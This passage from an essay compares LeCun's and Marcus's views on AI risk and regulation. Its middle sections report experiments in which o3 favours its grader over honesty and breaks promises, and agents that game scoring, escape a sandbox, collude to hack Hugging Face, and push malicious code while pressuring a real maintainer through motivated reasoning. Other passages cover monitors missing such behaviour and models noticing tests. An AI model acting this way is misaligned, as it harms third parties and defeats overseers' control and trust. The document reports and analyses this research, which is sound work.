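This diagnosis weakens the 2019 essay, at least for LLMs. LeCun and Zador had argued that machines would lack a survival instinct because they hadn't evolved. But humans, who did evolve, wrote the text that LLMs imitate, so LLMs could pick up some human drives. LeCun doesn't draw that conclusion. He told the reporters in Seoul that companies can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers. In Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he says that almost no current agents can predict the outcome of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous". He seems to see these agents as careless, but without ambitions of their own.

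LeCun and Bengio disagree less than LeCun's post suggests. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Bengio admitted that he could have explained his idea better. Companies want agents that pursue goals, and he now hopes that a predictor without goals could make the monitors around those agents more reliable. LeCun's machine also depends on accurate prediction, since its guardrails work only if it correctly predicts which actions would break them. The two still disagree about how far to trust a system that optimizes. LeCun expects it to stay within the limits people write, while Bengio expects a sufficiently capable one to find gaps in them.

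### Experiments on unwanted aims

By 2025 researchers could test part of this dispute on real models. In the 2019 thread, LeCun had said that the AI systems of the time were trained in advance and then carried out their tasks "with no regards to the objective". They therefore could not depart from their original behavior on their own. If that were still true, models should not start trying to satisfy the process that scores them during training.

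Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI examined this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They studied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. A model might learn to do what its developers intend or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend.

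The researchers therefore changed what the models believed about the grader. A model may suspect a trap if the grader's wishes appear in its instructions, so they trained it on invented memos, news articles and academic papers, about 4,600 for each preference they wanted to plant. In one version, the grader preferred double quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. A second copy of the model read documents with the preferences reversed. If R is the share of programs that use double quotation marks, the measure is

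R(grader wants double, leadership single) − R(grader wants single, leadership double).

The result is positive for a model that follows the grader, negative for one that follows the leadership, and about zero for one that ignores both.

The researchers checked the method on three models, each trained to please a known party (users, the grader or the leadership). On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. It was less reliable for the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader in three other sets of tests.

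They then tested four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that was meant to improve its abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader on average. This increase was clear in two of the four main sets of tests and mixed in the other two. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between other parties, such as users and the leadership.

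Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also planted beliefs about honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use an editing tool, then finds it can't finish the job without the tool. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
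|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was already breaking its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the ones that praised finishing the task didn't make it dishonest. The documents about honesty made it behave well, apparently because it had learned from them that honesty was to its advantage. The pattern was similar in a second test, in which the model had to decide whether to falsify reports to a regulator.

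A summary of the work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a smaller case that needed no planted beliefs. A user asked a late snapshot of the model for a random odd number, but a stray note in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

The team also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to cheat on coding tests. Cheating raised the average gap in the grader's favor from 33 to 86 points in one model, but only from 2 to 15 in the other. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Their results don't show that any model wants power or survival. They also don't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or to get something else.

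Other experiments have looked for worse behavior, with mixed results. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic. The model learned to cheat and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage, including of the study's own code. When a team at the UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with open models, the cheating appeared reliably but the wider misbehavior did not. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026) also describes models that learned to cheat without becoming badly misaligned.

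Milder problems are easier to produce. In the four test environments of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), models learned shortcuts such as appearing safe only when a situation resembled a test. Sometimes their ordinary scores stayed the same or improved, so someone watching only the scores would not have noticed the shortcuts. A mathematical toy model in *Physics of RL* (2026) suggests that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, because pleasing the grader works on every task, while most other habits work only on some.

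Some evidence supports LeCun's optimism. OpenAI reported in 2026 that adding a small amount of training in good traits made a model more truthful and more open to correction. The model also did better on dozens of other tests, including ones for deception and harmful advice, and was harder to steer toward harm. Training in good traits, like training in bad ones, can evidently affect a model's behavior more broadly.

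LeCun could fairly answer that all of these experiments used LLMs, which he already considers unsafe, and that none of them tested a planner with fixed guardrails. But the experiments count against the more general claim in his 2019 essay that intelligence will serve whatever goals people set for it. Nobody at OpenAI wanted o3 to put satisfying its grader ahead of keeping its promises, but training meant to make it more capable had that effect.

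His own design wouldn't entirely avoid the problem either. A machine that always minimizes its written cost optimizes only for its grader, because the cost function is the grader. Engineers could at least read the fixed parts of that function, whereas the o3 researchers needed thousands of fake documents to find out what their model was following. But any mistake in the function would directly affect the machine's behavior. The critic, the world model and any network that scores human suffering would also have to be trained, and they could learn shortcuts of their own.

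AMI Labs could test this long before it has a product. It could put a small version of the machine in a simulated kitchen, give it a rule about knives, and set a task it can finish sooner by getting around the rule. If the machine got around the rule more often as its world model improved, that would be evidence for Byrnes and Russell. A machine that kept to the rule however good its model became would be better evidence for LeCun's view than his analogy with jets.

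## How each judges extinction and the runaway AI agents of 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post spread widely, and Coxon soon repeated the warning to the television journalist Anderson Cooper. Marcus and LeCun both rejected the warning within a month. They agree more about extinction than about almost any other question on AI's dangers, though Marcus rules out less than LeCun does.

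### Marcus on extinction, from 2023 to 2026

Marcus's view has changed little in three years. In March 2023 he would not rule out extinction, but he gave no serious estimate of how likely it was. In an AFP interview that June, published by CGTN as *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'*, he said, "I'm not personally that concerned about extinction risk, at least for now". He thought the scenarios were not concrete enough. He had signed the letter asking for a pause, but he did not sign the later one-sentence statement by Sam Altman of OpenAI and many others that called for reducing "the risk of extinction" from AI.

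He was more worried about a disaster people would bring on themselves. He said someone might use AI to disrupt the financial markets, Americans might wrongly blame Russia, and the quarrel might escalate to nuclear war. He added, "Extinction? I don't know." Several steps in this scenario are doubtful, but it doesn't require a machine with aims of its own.

Marcus gave his fullest answer three years later. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) denies that this will happen by 2030. He does not believe that machines are trying to take over the world, "at least not at present nor anytime soon". He adds that they are not superintelligent yet, though he presumes they will be one day. Even if machines were superintelligent and trying to take over, and nobody could unplug them, he argues that someone would still have to explain how every last human would die.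 He says he has never seen anyone do this well.

He thinks the best attempt is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They argue that current methods produce machines with goals that nobody chose, and that a superintelligent machine with such goals would kill everyone while pursuing them. Killing people could free up land, energy and materials for the machine, or stop them from building a rival, so it would not need to hate them. Marcus reviewed the book for *The Times Literary Supplement* when it came out, and he still recommends it as a call to take AI risk seriously. But he found its account of how humanity would die unconvincing. He also thinks that people who imagine a war between humans and machines know very little about war.

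His argument has the form of a product. Let a be the chance that someone builds a superintelligent machine by a given date, b the chance that such a machine would try to take over, c the chance that people would then fail to stop it, and d the chance that everyone would die as a result. The chance of extinction by this route is

a × b × c × d.

Suppose the first three are each 50%, which is far higher than Marcus would accept for 2030, and the last is 2%. The total is then 0.25%. For the total to reach 10%, the four numbers would have to average about 56%. (This is a geometric mean, since 0.56 multiplied by itself four times is about 0.1.)

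The calculation makes Marcus's case look stronger than it is, because each number is a probability given that the earlier steps have happened. d applies only once people face a machine that wants control and have failed to stop it, so 2% may be much too low. Yudkowsky has long compared this to playing chess against a far stronger player, where a beginner can't predict which moves will beat him but can be fairly sure that he will lose.

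The chess comparison answers the complaint that nobody can describe the winning moves, but it does less to show that losing means extinction. A lost chess game ends in one way, whereas people who lost control of the world might be killed, ignored or kept alive for some purpose. People also live on every continent, and killing the last few million would be a different task from killing the first few billion. Marcus is right that this step has had less careful argument than the others, but that is a reason to be unsure about d, not evidence that it is tiny.

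### How LeCun differs

LeCun is more dismissive. In an interview published on October 1, he told Forlini that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. In the headline, he also has "zero concerns" about extinction, but in the article those words describe his reaction to that summer's incidents with runaway AI agents. Dismissing those incidents is arguably bolder, since they had actually happened.

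Marcus's first two steps are about the present, and both will weaken if machines become much more capable or start to show a desire for control. He also allows for a catastrophe that falls short of extinction. LeCun already expects machines to match people in every domain one day and still isn't worried, because he thinks designers can give them safe objectives. His confidence therefore depends on his being right about instrumental convergence and guardrails, so evidence that machines are hard to control should trouble him more than it troubles Marcus.

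In another post that September, which Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus* quotes at length, Marcus said that Coxon was exaggerating what AI would do soon. He also called Coxon's account of how people think inside the two laboratories "disconcerting (and plausible)". Marcus believed Coxon's report of what his colleagues feared, but he did not accept that they were right to fear it, and he had called their thinking "self-indulgent and dangerous". Josh Marshall, the site's founder, instead took "plausible" to mean that Marcus found the danger itself plausible on a longer timescale.

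### Complaints about the people who give the warnings

Both men say that warnings of extinction do harm, but the harms they describe are nearly opposite. Marcus thinks the warnings have made AI companies rich, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever "Doomers" announce that AI will kill everyone. He estimates that the people who give such warnings have received close to a billion dollars, and says that none of the safety research they paid for has solved the main problem. He adds that helping OpenAI and Anthropic could be among the most harmful things people have ever done.

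LeCun told Forlini that Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, were frightening the public with their warnings and running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". He traced the fear to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that has given much of its attention and money to the risks of AI. He called the movement "super toxic" and said "paranoia" led its followers in AI laboratories to make bad decisions.

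A claim that a product could end the world also implies that it is extremely powerful, so it may attract investors while scaring the public. Some history supports Marcus, since the founders of both OpenAI and Anthropic gave the dangers of AI as a reason for starting their companies. But investors also have ordinary reasons to back firms whose sales are growing, and in 2026 they gave LeCun's start-up about a billion dollars while he was telling people not to be afraid. Marcus's argument is also awkward for him personally, because he signed the 2023 pause letter that he lists among the Doomers' publicity successes.

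LeCun's charge is mostly about motives. He pointed out to Forlini that Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded a large philanthropy with ties to effective altruism. These ties might explain why some people at Anthropic came to worry about AI, but they have no bearing on whether those people are right. They also don't explain why Hinton and Bengio are deeply concerned.

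The people they criticize have answered some of this. Amodei denies being an effective altruist, and Anthropic says its employees hold a range of views. Coxon wrote that the fear was "not a marketing stunt" and that executives tended to soften their language for the press. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, agreed with him the same week. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", he wrote, putting the chance above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was doing its best, but said it had no plan yet for making a superintelligent machine safe and was "not clearly on track" to get one.

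This is a good answer to the suggestion that the companies are pretending, and Marcus accepts it. He finds it terrifying that people believe such things and keep building AI. His complaint about the effect of the warnings still stands, because a sincere warning can raise as much money as a cynical one. Hubinger's estimate also runs to about 2036, so someone could accept it and still agree with Marcus about 2030.

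Marshall doubts that such estimates mean much. He compares them to young founders' pitches to investors and says nobody has a method for working out such a number. He has a point, since a one-time event has no record of similar events to check an estimate against. But the reasons behind an estimate matter, and Hubinger gave one that outsiders can examine when he said his own company doesn't know how to solve the problem.

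Marcus and LeCun have also both asked why anyone who feared extinction would work on AI. Marcus told AFP in 2023 that it was "a pretty fair question to ask". LeCun, while still at Meta, was much ruder about Amodei. According to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, he wrote that a "doomer" who kept working on AGI must be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt", or else must believe that only he was enlightened enough to be trusted with it. Anthropic usually answers that powerful AI is coming whatever it does, so it is better to have cautious people among the leaders. That position is coherent, although any company in a race can claim the same.

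### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Two incidents in July 2026 gave both men something more concrete to argue about. In the first, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran them as agents in an isolated environment, or sandbox, with some safeguards turned off to measure their full abilities. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

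Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to the police before knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its models were responsible. Booth (2026) writes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that the breach was serious but had limited immediate consequences, and that observers saw it as the first real case of the "loss of control" researchers had long feared.

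OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate on its premises for six days. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

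Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks because of a mistake in the setup. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored their work, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how that program worked. Some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents then active on the shared message board quickly joined in. The investigators found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. The agents took part anyway because they expected the results to be useful to the others and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

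The investigators looked mainly at July 7 to 13 and did not examine how OpenAI had responded. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted there. They took no payment.

Other reports show that OpenAI monitored its agents poorly. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company did not know its agents were attacking Hugging Face at the time. There had been earlier warnings. Agents had communicated in unexpected ways in May, and in early July they had compromised an internal system and caused an outage. Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026) reports that the company missed some of these signs and failed to act on others.

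### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

The second incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its staff gave agents a simulated computer network and asked them to retrieve a protected piece of data. They ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond the test in ten of those runs and took 19 actions against real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

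In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real, public software project unrelated to the test, then used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of harm. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on July 28, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so none of them had escaped from a sandbox. It had also turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. Some runs had faulty instructions that made the task look impossible, but other agents misbehaved even though they had everything they needed. The institute hadn't told the agents to deceive anyone, but it hadn't forbidden it either, because it had assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need telling. It admitted that it had been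 too slow to reconsider the risk of internet access as models became more capable.

Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Arghire (2026) reports in *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* that the company judged the behavior severe.

### Replaying the attack

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. That suggested it might have made an innocent factual mistake. If it really believed the maintainer was fictional, better information should have stopped it.

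Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for the institute. Agents on long tasks regularly replace the record of their work with a summary to keep it from growing too long to read. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue for up to 50 steps in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they gave it the same edited summary and asked whether an attack would be within the rules and whether it would hurt anyone.

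After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would break the rules and harm a real person, but it still attacked when it went back to work. Even with 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample.

The researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack. This worked much better, but Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Järviniemi and colleagues note that such an instruction would normally come from the user or developer, and might work better if it did.

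They argue that Mythos 5 engaged in a kind of "motivated reasoning". They listed 15 clearly invalid arguments that models gave about the maintainer. One was that he must be an AI because his project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. Every invalid argument they found supported the conclusion that he was simulated, which let the model continue. Random errors would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them.

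Other models behaved similarly in the replay. Six of the seven the researchers tested often kept attacking in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. To see how widespread the problem was, the team also built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model works on a security challenge and could attack an outsider. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the reason it gave most often for stopping short.

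| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Against the rules or harmful |
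| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The low figures for Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, look encouraging, but these models suspected that they were being tested far more often than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. The researchers could not tell whether the later models were better behaved or better at noticing tests. GPT-6 Astra's figure is also hard to interpret, because it stated in 89% of its runs that its tools' results were fake, so it might act differently in a real network. GPT-5.5's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because practical obstacles were the main thing stopping it.

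### Bad containment or reckless companies

LeCun told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable". He said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed sandboxes that were "leaky and horribly designed". In *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*, Constantin (2026) also reports LeCun's view that many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

Much of this is true of the Hugging Face case. The isolation failed, OpenAI had warnings, and nobody noticed the attack while it was going on. OpenAI's report says that the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the agents' behavior as unsafe. The British case fits less well, since that sandbox didn't leak. The institute had left the agents free to use the internet and misjudged what they would do with it. LeCun could fairly call that bad design too, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment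 failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. It also says that failures of alignment contributed.

His claim that the agents did exactly what people asked is much harder to defend. They were pursuing the goals of their tests, at least at first, but nobody had asked them to attack outsiders, and some of OpenAI's agents gave up their assigned tasks to help a group that wasn't supposed to exist. The claim makes sense only if "what they've been asked to do" means getting a passing score by any available route. An agent that does that is very close to Russell's coffee robot, and LeCun had said in 2019 that only very stupid people would build such a machine without safeguards.

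The replay is a still bigger problem for his position, because telling the model the truth did not stop the attacks, as it would have if the model had only misunderstood who was real. The direct order gives him some support. It cut attacks from every sample to about one in eight, which suggests that explicit limits matter a great deal. But an eighth of 700 agents is still nearly 90 agents. Better monitoring may not catch them all, since a model that has convinced itself its target is simulated leaves an innocent-looking record. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5 in a separate incident for this reason.

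LeCun's best reply is that all of these agents were language models, which he has called "intrinsically unsafe". His own design might resist motivated reasoning better, because its world model would learn from whether its predictions came true, and a separate module would decide what to do. Training would not reward the world model for mistaking a person for a character in a game, provided that the task never influenced how it learned. Nobody has tested this yet. Meanwhile, companies are deploying language-model agents widely, and it is odd to call a technology intrinsically unsafe and have "zero concerns" about what it does.

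Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That fits the table, in which three of the eight models were stopped mostly by practical obstacles, and a more capable model will get past more of these. But people did stop the agents in both cases, which gives some support to Marcus's point about unplugging machines. The institute needed an hour once its alarm went off. OpenAI's agents had several days, because people can use an off switch in time only if they know there is a reason to.

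Marcus blames the incidents on reckless companies that the law should restrain. The record at OpenAI supports him on recklessness, and the replay supports his older complaint that nobody can make these systems reliably do what people want. His phrase "mediocre AI" is less accurate. The investigators described the attack on Hugging Face as extraordinarily complex, and agents that could manage it were not mediocre at computer security, however poor their judgment. The incidents also show that a machine can do something seriously wrong without seeking power, since these agents did so to pass a test. The first step in Marcus's argument against extinction, that machines have no motive to take over, is therefore less reassuring about smaller disasters than it might seem.

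Neither incident involved a product on sale, which complicates the legal remedy. OpenAI's attack came mostly from an unreleased model during an internal test. The British incident happened inside a government institute, with the usual filters off. The institute made a mistake of its own, then reported what had happened within a week. A law that applied only when a company released a model to the public would have applied too late for the first incident and not at all to the second.

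## What Marcus asks governments to do

Marcus wants the law to be strictest when a company offers an AI system to millions of people. He set out most of his proposals in 2023, in testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on May 16 and in written answers to senators' questions on June 13. He has changed little in them since.

### The Senate hearing

Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, opened it with a recording of what seemed to be his own voice. Software had cloned the voice from his Senate speeches, and ChatGPT had written the words. Marcus's written statement similarly opened with a news story that GPT-4 had invented. In his spoken testimony, he gave real cases instead. According to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he described a chatbot that accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a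 *Washington Post* article that didn't exist. He also described a system that coached a user who claimed to be a 13-year-old girl on how to deceive her parents so that she could travel with a 31-year-old man.

Marcus blamed a "perfect storm" of irresponsible companies, wide release, too little regulation and unreliable technology. Only the last is a technical fault, so he could expect laws to help even if engineers made no progress on it. As a "vital first step", he wanted independent scientists to examine AI systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial. In the long run, he thought the world might need a neutral international body for AI safety, modeled on CERN, the physics laboratory that many European countries fund together.

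CERN does research but has no authority over research done elsewhere. A month earlier, in *The Economist*, Marcus and Anka Reuel, a computer scientist at Stanford, had proposed an international agency for AI that would work on governance as well as technical problems. Sam Altman of OpenAI, who was also testifying, instead compared such a body to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sends inspectors to nuclear sites. Marcus never settled how much power his agency should have. When Senator Dick Durbin asked how it would get authority over every country, Marcus said the question was probably "over my pay grade".

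Marcus argued that companies would welcome global rules, because otherwise they might have to train a separate, expensive model for each of 190 countries. But a company can usually adapt one model to local rules with filters and instructions, without retraining it, which weakens his argument.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses for specific reforms in plain English. Marcus gave him three:

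- a safety review before wide release, like the one the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) carries out before a drug goes on sale
- a nimble agency that monitors systems before and after release and can recall them
- public money for research on trustworthy AI, instead of just making models bigger

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, asked whether Marcus really wanted the six-month pause in the letter he had signed that March. Marcus said he had taken the letter "spiritually, not literally" and had signed it to draw attention to the problems. He instead favored a moratorium on deployment until companies had good safety cases. A safety case is a documented argument, open to outside review, that a system is safe enough to deploy.

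### The written answers

Four weeks later, Marcus (2023) expanded these ideas into eight measures in *Replies to Senate Queries*. He asked for a national agency that would watch for new risks and find gaps in existing law, and for work toward a global agency to coordinate policy. An FDA-like regime would weigh the risks and benefits of large deployments, and government-backed audits would check systems after release for problems such as bias and medical misinformation. Companies would have to reveal much more about their training data. Independent scientists would get the power to evaluate systems, and the government would fund research on AI that can reason about human values. He also asked for "the licensing and watermarking of AI systems" so that people could trace liability.

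He also wanted a new liability law to make companies responsible for harm they cause indirectly, for instance when criminals use their tools to run armies of bots. He admitted he was no expert on organizing agencies, but suggested starting from the FDA's organization chart. A commissioner would lead the agency, and its directors might specialize in kinds of AI, such as chatbots or driverless cars, or in risks such as cybercrime.

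### What "licensing" means

Marcus used the word "licensing" for three things he asked for: permission to release a system, a way of tracing harm, and payment to the owners of training data.

Altman raised the idea of requiring a license in his opening statement. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without one and asked Altman whether AI tools should need one too. Altman said yes. Graham then asked whether an agency "more nimble and smarter than Congress" should oversee them. Marcus answered "Absolutely", agreeing to the agency but not yet to a license. He endorsed a license later, when Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, asked what sort of scheme he had in mind. He said a company should have to make a safety case and explain why the benefits outweigh the harms "in order to get that license".

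Altman, by contrast, wanted licenses for both developing and releasing models above a certain level of ability. He told Hirono that the scheme was meant for the approach to AGI, not for the models of the day. Marcus told the senators that AGI was not close, guessing it was 50 years away. He wanted to license the release of systems that companies were already building, and didn't ask for a license to do research.

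In his written answers, a license is more a means of identification, like the plate on a car. A watermark is a hidden pattern that a company's software leaves in the text or images it produces. It could show whose model wrote a million emails sent by a fraudster. This would help against careless users, but a determined criminal can often remove the pattern by rewording the text, or can run an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and change) with the watermark switched off.

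On copyright, Marcus wrote, "If you train on it, you buy a license to it." Companies would have to get the owner's consent and negotiate a price. After perhaps three years, any system that could not identify the sources of its output and pay their creators would lose legal access to copyrighted work. This may be the most drastic proposal in either document. If Congress had adopted it at once, the deadline would have fallen in mid-2026, and today's LLMs still can't reliably trace a sentence back to the works that influenced it. The rule would have favored designs with explicit records, which Marcus has recommended for most of his career.

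### From a pilot to 100 million users

Marcus's scheme can treat the same model in two very different ways, depending on how many people will use it. Suppose a company builds a chatbot that answers questions about medicines, and one answer in 100,000 is dangerously wrong. (These numbers are invented, since he gave none.)

The company starts with a research pilot, in which 1,000 patients each ask five questions a day for 20 days. Marcus thought small research deployments should face "minimal requirements", such as simple registration, so the company tells the agency what it is doing and goes ahead. The pilot produces 100,000 answers, so on average one of them is dangerous. The chance that none is dangerous is

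(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 37%.

A pilot with no accidents is therefore fairly weak evidence that the chatbot is safe.

The company then wants to offer the same model to 100 million people. If each person asks five questions a day, the model will give 500 million answers a day, and 5,000 of them will be dangerous. The company now needs a safety case, even though the model hasn't changed. It might argue that its chatbot makes fewer mistakes than people searching the web, and that the chatbot tells anyone with urgent symptoms to see a doctor.

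Outside experts would review the argument and could demand more data or further safeguards. They would probably ask whether the test questions were in the training data, because a model can score well on questions it has memorized. Marcus told the senators that this is why nobody can interpret such a test without knowing what the model was trained on. The experts might also want a bigger test. To be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 100,000 is dangerous, the company would need about 300,000 test answers with no dangerous ones.

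If the case succeeded, the company would get its license, and auditors would keep checking the chatbot after release. Marcus also suggested releasing a system to a million or ten million people before offering it to a hundred million. With a million users, this chatbot would give about 50 dangerous answers a day. Auditors would have a good chance of noticing them, and the agency could act before the number grew a hundredfold.

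### Why the proposals don't depend on AGI

There are good reasons to inspect the medicine chatbot even though it isn't close to AGI and has no aims of its own. Most of Marcus's list follows from his argument that unreliable systems are dangerous when many people use them. Users can't predict which answers will be wrong, so someone should test a system before millions rely on it. Audits have to continue after release because rare errors show up only when many people use the system. Victims often can't tell which company's software harmed them, and without traceability and liability the company would have little reason to care. Even the global agency can be justified simply by the fact that fraud and propaganda cross borders.

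Marcus wants the research money for a more technical problem. He told Hirono that developers train a model to recognize harm by labeling examples, and the model then compares new requests with them. He expected it to miss harms unlike any of the examples, much as his small networks of 1998 failed on odd numbers, and thought that fixing this might take new technology.

He also said that large fleets of driverless cars and robots raise the same issues as chatbots, although people don't fear that driverless cars will take over the world. Someone could accept all these proposals and still believe that AGI is impossible.

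Marcus wanted a new Cabinet-level organization. He told Durbin that the risks were too numerous, and the technology too complicated, for each existing agency to work alone. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, agreed that AI could do harm but told Graham she didn't think a new agency was needed. She wanted existing regulators to enforce different rules for different uses, much as in the European Union's AI Act. Hirono also objected to IBM's approach, saying that the same chatbot can write a joke or help with election fraud. A regulator that looks only at the intended use of a general-purpose model won't learn much about what people will do with it.

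### Objections to the scheme

Altman warned the senators about rules that a company like OpenAI could afford to follow but a smaller one could not, and Marcus fully agreed. His scheme requires only a simple registration for small deployments. It leaves the expense of lawyers and tests to large firms, since one with 100 million users can usually afford them.

But if the number of users decides who needs a safety case, one of Marcus's own examples would not have needed one when it was released. He told Hirono that he was frightened by Auto-GPT, a free program from an independent developer that let a language model write code and use the internet. He wanted an outside agency to be satisfied about cybersecurity before anyone released such a program. Requiring safety cases from small developers too would cover programs like this, but it would bring back the burden on those developers. Marcus could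 add a test based on what a system can do, and he told Blumenthal that internet access deserved particular concern, especially if it let a system order equipment or chemicals.

Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, doubted that regulators could keep up. He said Congress could create ten new agencies, but unless they had money and scientific expertise, the companies would "run circles around them". Marcus's answer is an agency with technical staff who work on AI full time, helped by outside scientists who review safety cases much as academics review each other's papers. In his copyright proposals, he also wanted companies to pay for the inspections. This would help with money more than with expertise, because many of the people who best understand the strongest models work for the companies that make them.

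The comparison with the FDA also has a weakness. A drug trial usually concerns one illness, a fixed dose and an outcome chosen in advance, whereas a chatbot has thousands of uses and its maker may change it every few weeks. There is no agreed test for showing that a chatbot is safe, and Marcus admitted that scientists still lacked good tools for detecting misinformation or a wide rise in cybercrime. A safety case does not need a single pass mark, because examiners can keep asking questions until they are satisfied. But that gives them a lot of discretion, and two panels might reach opposite verdicts on the same model. A further difficulty is that some newer models often suspected they were in a test during the 2026 replay of the Mythos 5 attack.

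Marcus himself raised the danger of regulatory capture, in which leading firms shape the rules to serve their own interests. He told Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, that the government might seem to act while only keeping out "the little players". Hawley thought agencies were normally captured. To guard against capture, Marcus mainly wants independent scientists to be able to see inside the systems. In his book *Taming Silicon Valley* (2024), he puts more weight on public pressure. He describes how technology companies influence opinion and policy, asks for several layers of oversight, and urges citizens to demand better laws.

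Leading firms can also gain from weak rules. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticized a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. He argued that the draft was much weaker than a bill already before Congress and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now.

Hawley preferred to let injured people sue. Marcus didn't rule out lawsuits, but said they could take a decade or more and that existing law had gaps, for example on mass misinformation. Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts would be slower than Congress, and Marcus said yes, "in some ways". Hawley's doubt looks more reasonable now, because by December 2026 Congress still hadn't passed the kind of law Marcus wanted, while many families and nine states had sued OpenAI. But the courts haven't been quick either,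 and have yet to decide most of these cases.

### His position in autumn 2026

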